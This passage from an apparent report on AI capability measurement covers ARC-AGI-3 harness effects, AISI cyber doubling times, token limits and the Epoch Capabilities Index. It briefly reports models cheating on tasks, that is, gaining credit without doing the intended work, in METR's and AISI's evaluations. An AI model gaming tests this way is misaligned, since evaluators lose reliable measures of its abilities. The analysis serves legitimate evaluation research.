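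Less than six months after the launch, ARC Prize tested Astra on private games with two harnesses. Its Standard harness is the same for every developer's model. Between actions it keeps the notes that the model chooses to write, but not the model's hidden reasoning. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features for managing context, the text a model has available as it works. It preserves the hidden reasoning and condenses long histories into summaries, a process called compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for six levels of reasoning effort:

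| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% reflects progress between models, because both scores come from tests without the provider's own context management. The difference between 62.7% and 99.9% mostly reflects the harness, because the model is the same, although the two scores come from different effort levels. The harness adds 36 points at maximum effort and 80 at low effort. Scores with the Provider Adapter are so close to 100% that they no longer show whether more effort helps.

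Strangely, Astra did better on the Standard harness with no hidden reasoning than with a little. ARC Prize does not explain the result, but Astra may have done more of its reasoning in the notes instead, which the harness keeps.

Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the standard harness, and admits that TNW's own launch coverage had made the same comparison. Of the 92-point gap, 55 points are the difference between the models on the same harness, and 37 are the difference between the harnesses with the same model. Sol would also have gained from the other harness. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction.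 Those games are easier than the private ones, so these scores can't be compared with Astra's.

A similar confusion was possible in May 2026, when one entry on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* listed a score of 63.1%, almost the same as Astra's official score in September. People report their own results on that leaderboard, and the entry covered only the public games. No official score had yet passed 2%.

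### What a fair harness should include

ARC Prize originally argued that a generally intelligent system should not need help designed for a particular test. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a game without a special harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had built after studying some of the public games. On another game it scored 0% either way. ARC Prize concluded that the model could read the grid and use the controls, and that such harnesses do not help with unfamiliar games. ARC Prize also argued in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* that the games isolate abstract reasoning.

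OpenAI's experiment casts doubt on that last claim. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its plans after every action, and once the history passed 175,000 characters, it also lost its earliest moves. OpenAI's two settings restored much of this information without telling the model anything about the games, and the model's score nearly tripled. Some of the apparent reasoning failures were therefore memory failures caused by the harness. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), a paper from November, offers another explanation, attributing performance on the benchmark to perception rather than planning.

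François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, accepted much of OpenAI's case. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he considers general settings fair if every customer can use them, but not a harness made for this benchmark. He acknowledged that letting each developer use its own settings could make comparisons less equal, and asked for clear reporting of settings and costs. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

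The Standard scores are the right ones for comparing developers' models. The 99.9% is a better guide to what a customer can do with Astra, because that run required only settings that customers can turn on and cost less than the run that scored 62.7%.

By September 2026, an assessor who remembered the 0.50% would have wrongly thought that AI could learn almost nothing from an unfamiliar game. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, so the 99.9% does not show that AI can learn any new task as well as a person. ARC Prize says that it is not claiming Astra is an artificial general intelligence.

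### Whether high scores overstate ability

Critics argue that developers train their models for the kind of test they will face. This can raise scores even if the training data contains no actual test questions. ARC Prize believes this happened with the two earlier ARC-AGI benchmarks, by accident or on purpose. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them and learn from the correct solutions. ARC Prize noticed that Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's own number-to-colour code when given a puzzle as a grid of numbers, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark.

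Claude Opus 5 drew the same suspicion when it raised the official ARC-AGI-3 record from 7.8% to 30.2% in July 2026, because Anthropic had developed the model after the benchmark's format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares this result with Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. On Witness, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and only tied with two other models. It did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unusual way.

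ARC Prize attributes the gain to better reasoning. It designed the private games to differ from the public ones, so memorised solutions are an unlikely explanation, but general practice at such games could still have helped. Ning thinks his results fit training on similar games, though he can't tell from them what data Anthropic used. Opus 5 may have had both better reasoning and more relevant practice. If so, its score overstates how well it would learn a task unlike a puzzle game.

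A company can also repeat a test under different conditions until the score improves, which the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy call "benchmaxxing". TNW reports that OpenAI changed five figures in its Astra announcement after publishing it, mostly in ways that favoured Astra. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI replied that scores routinely change in the last hours before a launch, because the model and its settings are still changing. He wants companies to say what they changed. His explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't account for why most of the changes favoured Astra.

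This objection does little to weaken the 99.9% score. ARC Prize ran the tests and published all 12 scores, and the lowest with the Provider Adapter was 96.7%. Picking the best setting mattered much more on the Standard harness, where scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%.

A third reason for doubt is that Astra's gains were smaller on other tests. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests, gave it 61 on a combined index, the same as its predecessor, according to TNW. Astra made up facts less often than its predecessor and did better at long office tasks, but it did worse at several other tasks, including scientific programming. These results are good evidence that the ARC-AGI-3 jump did not extend to every kind of work, but weaker evidence that Astra was no better overall, because the index may have been out of date. Artificial Analysis replaced the index the next day with a version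 that had harder tasks and more private questions.

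## How the UK AI Security Institute revised its cyber trend

Once models can complete a test's hardest tasks, it becomes difficult to measure how good they are or how fast they are improving. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that compared Chinese and American models on cyber tasks, had this problem in May 2026. In November 2025 it had estimated that the length of cyber tasks the best models could complete was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted, but AISI's tasks were too short to measure how much better.

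### Fitting a doubling time

AISI measures time horizons, as METR does for software, on a set of small, self-contained cybersecurity exercises. Its post of May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, describes the method:

1. AISI gives each task a human time. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest.
2. Each model attempts the tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.
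3. From the model's success rates, AISI estimates the length of task at which it would succeed 80% of the time.
4. AISI fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the models that were the most capable of their time.

By this method, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

An exponential curve becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

log₂ H = a + m / D

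where H is the best model's horizon, m is the number of months since the start of the record, a sets the starting level and D is the doubling time. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time. Over six months, the two trends predict growth of

2^(6/8) ≈ 1.7 times, with a doubling time of 8 months

2^(6/4.7) ≈ 2.4 times, with a doubling time of 4.7 months

A 16-minute horizon would grow to 27 minutes in six months on the first trend and 39 minutes on the second. After a year, it would be 45 minutes on the first trend and 94 on the second.

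AISI calls the exponential an imperfect model, neither a prediction nor a fixed law. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* provides some evidence for choosing it, reporting that an exponential fitted METR's data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. But if the growth rate is rising, a single exponential fitted to the whole record will underestimate recent growth, and each refit will give a shorter doubling time.

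### From 8 months to 4.7

AISI published its first estimate in December 2025, when its *Frontier AI Trends Report* said that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. AISI kept its February estimate internal until May. Between February and May, an outsider who had read everything AISI published on the subject would still have been using a doubling time that AISI had replaced.

The 4.7-month estimate covers the period since late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. AISI's post gives no starting date for the 8-month estimate, so some of the revision may come from leaving out an earlier, slower period rather than from the newer models.

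Both fits also use few models, and one model at the end of a short record can change the slope a lot. Suppose five models appear four months apart, with horizons that double exactly every 8 months. A sixth appears four months later with four times the horizon that the trend predicts. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of all six horizons then gives a doubling time of 5.1 months.

To see whether this had happened, AISI repeated the February fit with one model left out each time. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, equivalent to growth of 2.8 to 2.3 times in six months, so no single model was responsible for the faster trend. However, this check can't detect a fault that all the fits share, because they all used the same tasks, human times and token limit.

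Errors in the human times may distort the trend less than they distort the horizons. If experts needed twice as long as AISI assumed for every task, every model's horizon would double, and the trend line would move up without becoming steeper. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler tested this on METR's data. No variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%, while a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The analyst could not test what happens if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the times for long tasks too short relative to the others and change the slope. AISI has the same weakness for long tasks, because it has only a few human timings for its six longest.

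Changing the tasks can change a trend even when no new model has appeared. In January 2026 METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks and new testing software. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. This steepened the trend, cutting the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. That is a doubling time about 20% shorter and a growth rate 26% higher, although METR describes it as 20% more rapid progress.

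### Six tasks and no ceiling

AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and it did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit.

These results set almost no upper limit on either model's horizon. One model's success rate might drop below 80% at 13 hours and another's at 100 hours, and both could solve all six tasks. In the logistic curve that METR uses, the 80% horizon is

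t = 2^((α − log 4) / β)

where α and β again stand for the model's ability and the steepness of the curve. If success hardly falls within the range of the test, β is close to zero and the horizon could be almost any large number. AISI's uncertainty ranges for the two models accordingly stretched a long way upwards.

Even the lower limit is uncertain, because it rests on only six tasks. A model with an independent 80% chance of solving each task would solve all six 0.8⁶ ≈ 26% of the time. Repeated attempts add little evidence, since a model that has solved a task once will probably solve it again. The results show that Mythos Preview could reliably do at least some tasks that take a day, but they are weak evidence about other tasks of that length.

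AISI later estimated the frontier horizon at roughly two hours with the 2.5-million-token limit. That seems low, given that one frontier model had a perfect record on the eight-hour tasks. Failures on shorter tasks could explain it, since AISI notes that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly. Going from Claude Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to two hours would be a 7.5-fold increase in about seven months, compared with 1.8-fold and 2.8-fold under the two trends. The comparison is rough because Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model on these tasks in September and AISI may have calculated the two figures differently.

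Success rates on harder tasks are another way to judge the jump. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 passed an average of 71.4% of AISI's expert-level tasks, Mythos Preview 68.6% and GPT-5.4 52.4%. GPT-5.5 therefore failed about two-fifths fewer of these tasks than GPT-5.4. AISI could measure this large improvement, but a pass rate can't be converted into months of progress without earlier models' results on the same tasks.

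### A second version of Mythos Preview

After its first tests of Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer checkpoint, a version saved later in the model's development. AISI ran it on two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a long attack from start to finish. The newer version completed the first range in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for the original, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The newer version also completed the second range, which no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts.

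The first comparison is weaker evidence of an improvement than it looks, because the newer version would get six or more of the nine successes about 18% of the time even if the two versions were equally good. The second range is better evidence. AISI concludes that its estimate of the frontier can change without the release of a new model. A capability estimate labelled only "Claude Mythos Preview" is therefore incomplete, because the name covers two versions with different results.

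### The effect of the token limit

AISI limited each task to 2.5 million tokens to compare models tested at different times. Without the limit, the latest models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. The limit had long seemed harmless, because older models got stuck early and extra tokens rarely helped them. That appears to have changed from November 2025 onwards. In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular reported that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger.

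In July 2026 AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported how much this affected the trend. With 50 million tokens per task, the horizon at the frontier rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper than at the lower limit. If the doubling time at the lower limit was still 4.7 months, this would make it

4.7 / 1.6 ≈ 2.9 months

and the horizon would grow about 4.1 times in six months instead of 2.4.

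The token limit slows the measured trend for two reasons. Longer tasks generally need more tokens, so a fixed limit tends to stop models on the longest tasks first, although Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks within the limit. Newer models also gain more than older ones from each extra token.

The lower limit shows how much more a model can do with the same number of tokens, and the higher limit is closer to what someone willing to spend more could get from it, so neither slope is the true one. Neither trend accounts for tokens getting cheaper, which would give newer models more tokens in a comparison at constant cost. The 14-hour figure is also partly an extrapolation, because the longest task in AISI's May suite is 12 hours.

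### METR's experience with the same models

METR reached the limit of its tests at about the same time. It estimated that an early version of Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of "at least 16 hours", and on 8 May it added a notice to its tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The model's 80% horizon, just over three hours, was still well within the range those tasks could measure.

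AISI used METR's 80% horizons to check its own trend. Those horizons had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024 without Mythos Preview, and every 4.0 months with it. Mythos Preview was therefore only slightly above the existing trend on software tasks, which suggests the jump was mainly in cyber skills. This may explain why the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, described frontier capabilities as remaining "on trend" while calling the new models' cyber performance extraordinary. The Forum has an interest in a reassuring account, but METR's 80% figures support that account for software.

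METR had a different problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, when it reported three values for the model's time horizon, depending on how it counted cheating. A model cheats when it gets credit for a task without doing the intended work. METR flags suspicious runs with software and by hand, then several people review them and decide the scores. Suppose a model succeeds honestly in 50 of 100 runs, fails in 30 and cheats in 20. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 62.5% if the tester discards those runs. Each choice gives a different curve and a different horizon. AISI's estimates may have the same problem, because in July AISI reported cheating in all its cyber evaluations.

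In November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models' ability on tasks a program can check was still growing exponentially. Models did worse on work that requires judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

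### One jump or a faster trend

In May, AISI said it was unclear whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were a one-time jump or the start of a faster trend. The two models came from different companies, which makes a fluke less likely. But both appeared in April 2026, so there was no data yet from after the jump.

Only that record can separate the two explanations directly. After a single jump, the horizon grows at the old rate from a higher level. On a faster trend, it keeps pulling away from the old line. The table shows growth after the jump if the doubling time stays at 4.7 months or falls by half:

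| Months after the jump | Doubling every 4.7 months | Doubling every 2.35 months | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 times | 2.4 times | 1.6 |
| 6 | 2.4 times | 5.9 times | 2.4 |
| 12 | 5.9 times | 34 times | 5.9 |

If each horizon may be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, three months of new results can't settle the question, and even six may not. A year probably could, if testers have tasks long enough to measure the result. AISI was right not to announce a new trend on the evidence it had in May.

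Unreleased models can shorten the wait because they fill the gaps between public releases. Zvi argues that results from Anthropic's unreleased models rule out that Mythos was a single step with no change of pace afterwards. Those results come from METR's study of the company, which used a general index of benchmarks and not cyber tasks.

It also helps to know what caused the jump, because a single improvement in training might not recur, while a continuing cause should keep progress fast. Infobae reports that METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's speedup to the use of AI in its own development and was confident that faster growth in computing was not responsible. If that is right, the cause should persist. But METR called the 80% figure very uncertain and warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later speedup.

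Measuring ability by task length could also make progress appear to accelerate. If cyber tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, as Nguyen and Fithian found for METR's tasks, a model with a 16-minute horizon needs only a small improvement to pass 30 minutes and nearly double its horizon. This could explain a doubling but not growth of 7.5 times.

### Evidence since May

By late November 2026, AISI had not published a new doubling time since the July comparison of token limits. Other results suggest that the rapid progress continued after April. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared OpenAI's September model with GPT-5.6 Sol on real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, so the test could still measure further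 improvement.

On 1 December AISI published results from its hardest cyber range so far. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI spent five months building the range, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. If horizons double every 4.7 months, they slightly more than double in the time it takes to build such a test.

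AISI had also become more willing to say that progress was accelerating. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes it as seeing "currently no evidence" that the acceleration will slow. The results make it less likely that the jump in April was isolated, because GPT-6 Astra is a second large advance within five months. They don't provide a new doubling time, because results from one cyber range aren't enough to fit a curve. The model also succeeded in every completed run, so the test again doesn't show the upper limit of its capabilities.

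The conditions were also easier than those of a real attack. AISI tested the models with their safeguards switched off, no human team defended the network, and a setup mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. These conditions limit how far the result applies to real organisations, but they matter less when comparing models that faced the same range.

Models that always succeed can still be compared on time and cost. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The Jakarta Post gives GPT-6.2 Astra's time as just over five hours, which may be the time of its fastest run.

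## Putting old and new models on one scale

AISI could compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol because both models attacked the same cyber range. Models released years apart seldom have a useful test in common, because many tests used in 2023 are now saturated and GPT-4 would get almost everything wrong on many current ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) links such models through other models that took both old and new tests.

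*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and applies it to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Google DeepMind paid for the work and two of its researchers took part, but Epoch AI says the index is its own independent product.

### The formula

The index predicts a model's score on a benchmark as

expected score = σ(a(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the benchmark's slope, which sets how fast scores rise with capability. The logistic function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1:

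σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%. The expected score approaches 100% for much stronger models and 0% for much weaker ones. The Elo formula for Go players has the same shape, with a second player in place of the benchmark. The score rises steeply with capability if the benchmark's questions are all about equally hard, because a small gain in capability takes a model from solving some of them to solving nearly all. It rises more gradually if the questions range from easy to very hard.

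In one example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 mini at medium reasoning effort scored 78% on a set of competition-style mathematics problems and 19% on FrontierMath. In the index, the model has a single capability score, and the gap reflects FrontierMath's greater difficulty.

Testers observe only the scores, so a program finds the values of C, D and a that bring the formula's predictions as close as possible to those scores. Ho and colleagues gave the program 1,324 scores but no release dates or computing power figures, so the fit included no assumption that newer models are better. The estimated capabilities still rose steadily over time.

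### One gain on three tests

With an invented slope of 0.1 per point, a gain of ten points in capability adds 0.1 × 10 = 1 to the number inside σ. This multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e, or about 2.72, on every test with that slope:

| Test | Score before | Odds before | Odds after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 19 | 51.6 | 98.1% |
| Medium | 50% | 1 | 2.72 | 73.1% |
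| Hard | 5% | 0.053 | 0.143 | 12.5% |

The model has improved by the same amount in all three rows. An assessor who looks only at the easy test sees a trivial gain of three percentage points, but on the hard test the new score is two and a half times the old one.

Real gains are also harder to distinguish from chance when scores are near the top of the scale. On an easy test with 100 questions, luck typically moves a score of 95% by about two points, so a three-point gain could easily be luck. On the medium test, luck typically moves the score by five points, far less than the gain of 23. Tests on which models score near the middle are therefore the most informative about capability, and the index gives them more weight.

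### Linking models through shared tests

Three invented models show how the link works, again with a slope of 0.1. An old model took only an easy test, a new model took only a hard one, and each scored 50%. A third model, released between them, took both tests and scored 88% on the easy one and 12% on the hard one.

σ(2) ≈ 0.88, so the third model is 20 points above the difficulty of the easy test

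σ(−2) ≈ 0.12, so it is 20 points below the difficulty of the hard test

The hard test is therefore 40 points harder than the easy one. The old model scored 50% on the easy test and the new model 50% on the hard one. A score of 50% places a model at the difficulty of the test it took, so the new model is 40 points ahead.

This comparison depends entirely on the third model's two scores. If a poor harness had reduced its score on the hard test from 12% to 5%, the hard test would appear 29 points above that model instead of 20, and the new model would appear 49 points ahead of the old one. One linking model also isn't enough to estimate the slopes, which the example assumed. The real index uses many links. Ho and colleagues left out models with three or fewer benchmark results, and Epoch AI still requires at least four. When Ho and colleagues relaxed this rule, more models received implausibly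 high or low estimates.

The scores alone can't fix the scale, however many links there are. C and D enter the formula only as a difference, so adding ten to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction. Neither does doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope. Somebody has to choose a zero and a unit size, as with a temperature scale. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the public index, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those models scored 1.81 and 2.65 on the paper's scale, so one unit on that scale equals 20 / 0.84, or about 24 index points.

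Scores on the index are meaningful only in comparison with each other. According to Epoch AI, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index was new. This rule is loose. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 155, five points above GPT-5, so the rule would give it a horizon of six hours, twice GPT-5's three. METR estimated 12 hours, though its wide interval includes six.

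The index can also correct impressions of how large a jump was. Ho and colleagues note that many people found the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 less impressive than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. On a version of their scale that includes older data, the three models score 1.01 (GPT-3), 1.62 (GPT-4) and 2.61 (GPT-5), so the second step was about 1.6 times as large as the first. One likely reason the second step seemed smaller is that OpenAI released several models in between. GPT-5 scores only 0.13 higher than one of these, o3, which scores 2.48. The estimate for GPT-3 is uncertain because few models from that period have results on enough tests.

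### Faster progress since 2024

To find out whether progress had sped up, Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the scores of record-setting models, using a program to find the date at which the slope changed. The result was April 2024. Capability grew by 0.352 units a year before then and 0.689 afterwards, 1.95 times as fast. On the index, that is a change from about 8 points a year to 16. Epoch AI repeated the analysis with data back to December 2021 and got about 8 and 15 points a year.

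In its September 2026 estimate, Epoch AI sorts models by type instead of date. It finds that the best reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points for the best non-reasoning models.

April 2024 is a puzzling date, since OpenAI released the first reasoning models that September. The discrepancy may come from the method, which fits two lines that have to meet and so can't show a sudden jump. On Epoch AI's newer trend lines, reasoning models started 4.7 points above the others and then improved faster. These two lines cross in February 2024 when extended backwards, so a sudden change in September could look like a gradual one that began months earlier.

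Ho and colleagues also tested the method on simulated data. In the simulation, capability grows steadily until 2027 and then twice as fast, while new benchmarks get harder at the old rate. Each simulated model is tested on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks, and the method uses only the scores. With moderate random variation, it detected the doubling within two to three months. Raising the variation from half that level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

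The method also gave many false alarms. When the simulated world contained no speedup, the program still reported a speedup in 38% of cases on average. This rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the amount of variation and the length of the record. Even if the program never missed a real speedup, an alarm would be only 1 / 0.38, or 2.6, times as likely with a speedup as without one. This ratio corresponds to the diagnosticity of a ball in the urn experiments. An assessor who thought a speedup was 20% likely before the alarm should then consider it about 40% likely.

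Ho and colleagues therefore treat an alarm as a reason to investigate, not as proof. The real speedup of 1.95 would not have triggered one because their threshold was 2. Epoch AI adds that a real acceleration may be more gradual than a single change of slope.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives better evidence for the 2024 speedup. It compares eight possible growth curves on the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests. The analysis fits each curve to the earlier scores and measures how well that curve predicts later ones, mainly up to six months ahead. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best overall, and all three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration.

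A fourth measure, from a programming benchmark called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. The benchmark allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies may not have trained their models for such conditions. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysts could have missed a change. But the three measures that did show acceleration consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers automatically and companies have concentrated their training, so they are weak evidence about other kinds of work.

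On individual measures, curves that keep getting steeper predicted almost as well as separate straight lines did. The data therefore do not show whether progress has settled at 14 points a year or is still accelerating.

### Judging the models of 2026

To judge whether a new record is a jump, an assessor can compare it with the trend on its release date. Epoch AI publishes a trend line for reasoning models, fitted to records up to June 2026, and a range that should contain the next record 90% of the time. The last two scores below come from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*:

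| Record-setting model | Release in 2026 | Score | Trend on that date | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March | 158.6 | 158.2 | 155.4–162.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 161.7 | 160.1 | 157.2–164.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 162.5 | 162.0 | 158.9–166.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | early September | 169 | 165.3 | 162.0–170.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 174 | 167.9 | 164.4–173.9 |

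The first three releases were almost exactly on trend. No model on Epoch AI's list beat Claude Fable 5 in June, July or August, and by the end of August the trend line was 2.5 points above the record. An assessor could have concluded then that progress was slowing. Ten weeks later, Claude Fable 5.2 was six points above the line, about five months ahead of the trend, and the same assessor might have concluded that progress had sped up.

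Claude Fable 5.2's score is only weak evidence of a speedup by itself. On an unchanged trend, each new record has a 5% chance of exceeding the top of its range. At least eight models set records in the year to November 2026, and if their scores vary independently around the line, the chance that one or more would do so is

1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34%

Epoch AI also changed its statistical method around the time of the release. Scores for models stronger than GPT-4 moved by about one point on average, which would be enough to bring the score of 174 back inside a range calculated by the old method. GPT-6 Astra was also above the line, which makes a speedup somewhat more likely. Bogaart and colleagues call the new score notable but "just one data point".

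The new method is Bayesian, meaning it gives a probability for each possible value of a model's capability. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) says this justifies the uncertainty ranges better and allows direct comparisons. Bogaart and colleagues report a 99% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, but only a 72% probability that it is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, so an assessor shouldn't treat the second ranking as settled.

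### Uneven abilities behind one number

Two models with the same index score can be good at different things. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the test of software repairs, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Greg Burnham analysed nearly the same data and found that a second number would capture much of the remaining variation. He called it "Claudiness", a combination of strong programming with weak vision and mathematics.

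A jump in a single field may therefore hardly affect the index, and a model built for one field can get a low score even if it excels there. Epoch AI acknowledges this and now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cyber skills. A model with a general score of 155 and a mathematics score of 160 does as well in mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160, but less well in other fields. The general score is still useful for broad comparisons. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the formula explained 81% of the variation in scores.

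### The choice of benchmarks

Epoch AI's index measures only what its benchmarks test, mostly subjects that are easy to mark. Anthropic has its own version, and Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, could not get a clear explanation of why the two differ. His best guess is that Anthropic's includes more tasks in which a model programs on its own, while advances in mathematics have more effect on the top of Epoch AI's scale. He would watch Anthropic's more closely because he thinks programming ability matters more for AI that helps to build better AI.

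Epoch AI tries to choose benchmarks that are varied, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated. Ho and colleagues recalculated the rate of progress 100 times, each time leaving out a random set of benchmarks. In 95% of the trials, the rate stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year, or about 10 to 15 index points. This shows that the rate does not depend on a few particular tests. But every trial drew on the same collection, so the trials can't show what would happen with different kinds of test. Arbitrary choices can also matter, because splitting one benchmark into two similar halves makes it count almost twice.

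Developers can also train for the benchmarks they know people will look at. Ho and colleagues checked for this by comparing benchmarks on which leading companies had published results with those on which they had not. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the first group, or about three index points. Random divisions of the benchmarks often gave a difference about as large, so this is not good evidence that developers trained for the published ones. But with only 19 benchmarks, the comparison could easily have missed a modest effect.

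Epoch AI thinks developers of models with public weights may train for benchmarks more aggressively than others. Kimi K3, a public-weights model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157.3 in July 2026, about four months after GPT-5.4 Pro passed that level. Its true lag may be longer if such training inflated its score.

A more basic objection is that the spacing of the scale comes from the assumptions of the statistical model, as it does with IQ. The essay *General capability* makes this objection in reply to Epoch AI, which says that in theory a gain from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Ho and colleagues' own results give the objection some support. They tried a formula in which scores rise in a straight line from 0 to 100%, and it fitted the data about as well as the logistic one, though the two space the same scores differently. On a single test, the logistic formula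 treats the rise from 95% to 98.1% as equal to the rise from 50% to 73.1%, while the straight-line formula makes the second more than seven times as large.

Claims about acceleration depend on how a scale spaces its scores, because stretching the upper part makes recent progress look faster. But METR's time horizon is measured in human working time, and its growth rate also rose in 2024, by 40% according to Epoch AI. This makes it less likely that the scale alone produced the speedup, but it doesn't show that the speedup extends beyond programming and mathematics.

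### Settings, faulty tests and revised scores

Many of the scores come from tests that different people ran with different harnesses. In the 2025 paper, Epoch AI had run only five of the benchmarks itself, with consistent settings. The other scores came from benchmark designers, developers and other outside sources. When a model had results from several settings, Ho and colleagues used the highest, which favours models that people have tested more often. They left out agents tuned for one benchmark.

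Developers may also publish only their best results. Epoch AI replies that its own tests and independent leaderboards reduce this bias because they report both good and bad scores. This holds where such results exist, but they don't make the test settings comparable.

Faulty questions also distort the scale, because the formula assumes a strong enough model can reach 100%. If faults limit scores on a test to 83.6%, as they may have done on SWE-bench Verified, even a perfect model would appear only 16 points above the test's difficulty at the invented slope of 0.1. Scores on enough other benchmarks can partly correct the estimate.

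New results also change old scores, since the program estimates everything together. Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0 in an analysis with data to December 2025, and 153.1 in the September 2026 edition. Difficult new benchmarks are a likely source of such revisions. While every model scores near zero on a test, the results provide little information about its difficulty, and Ho and colleagues think the program tends to overestimate it. A revision of one point equals nearly four weeks of progress at the current rate. This matters little when comparing GPT-4 with GPT-6 Astra, but it can reverse the order of two close rivals or move a release from one side of the 90% range to the other. An assessor comparing an old model with a new one should take both scores from the same edition of the index.

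## Rules for when an AI system must be assessed again

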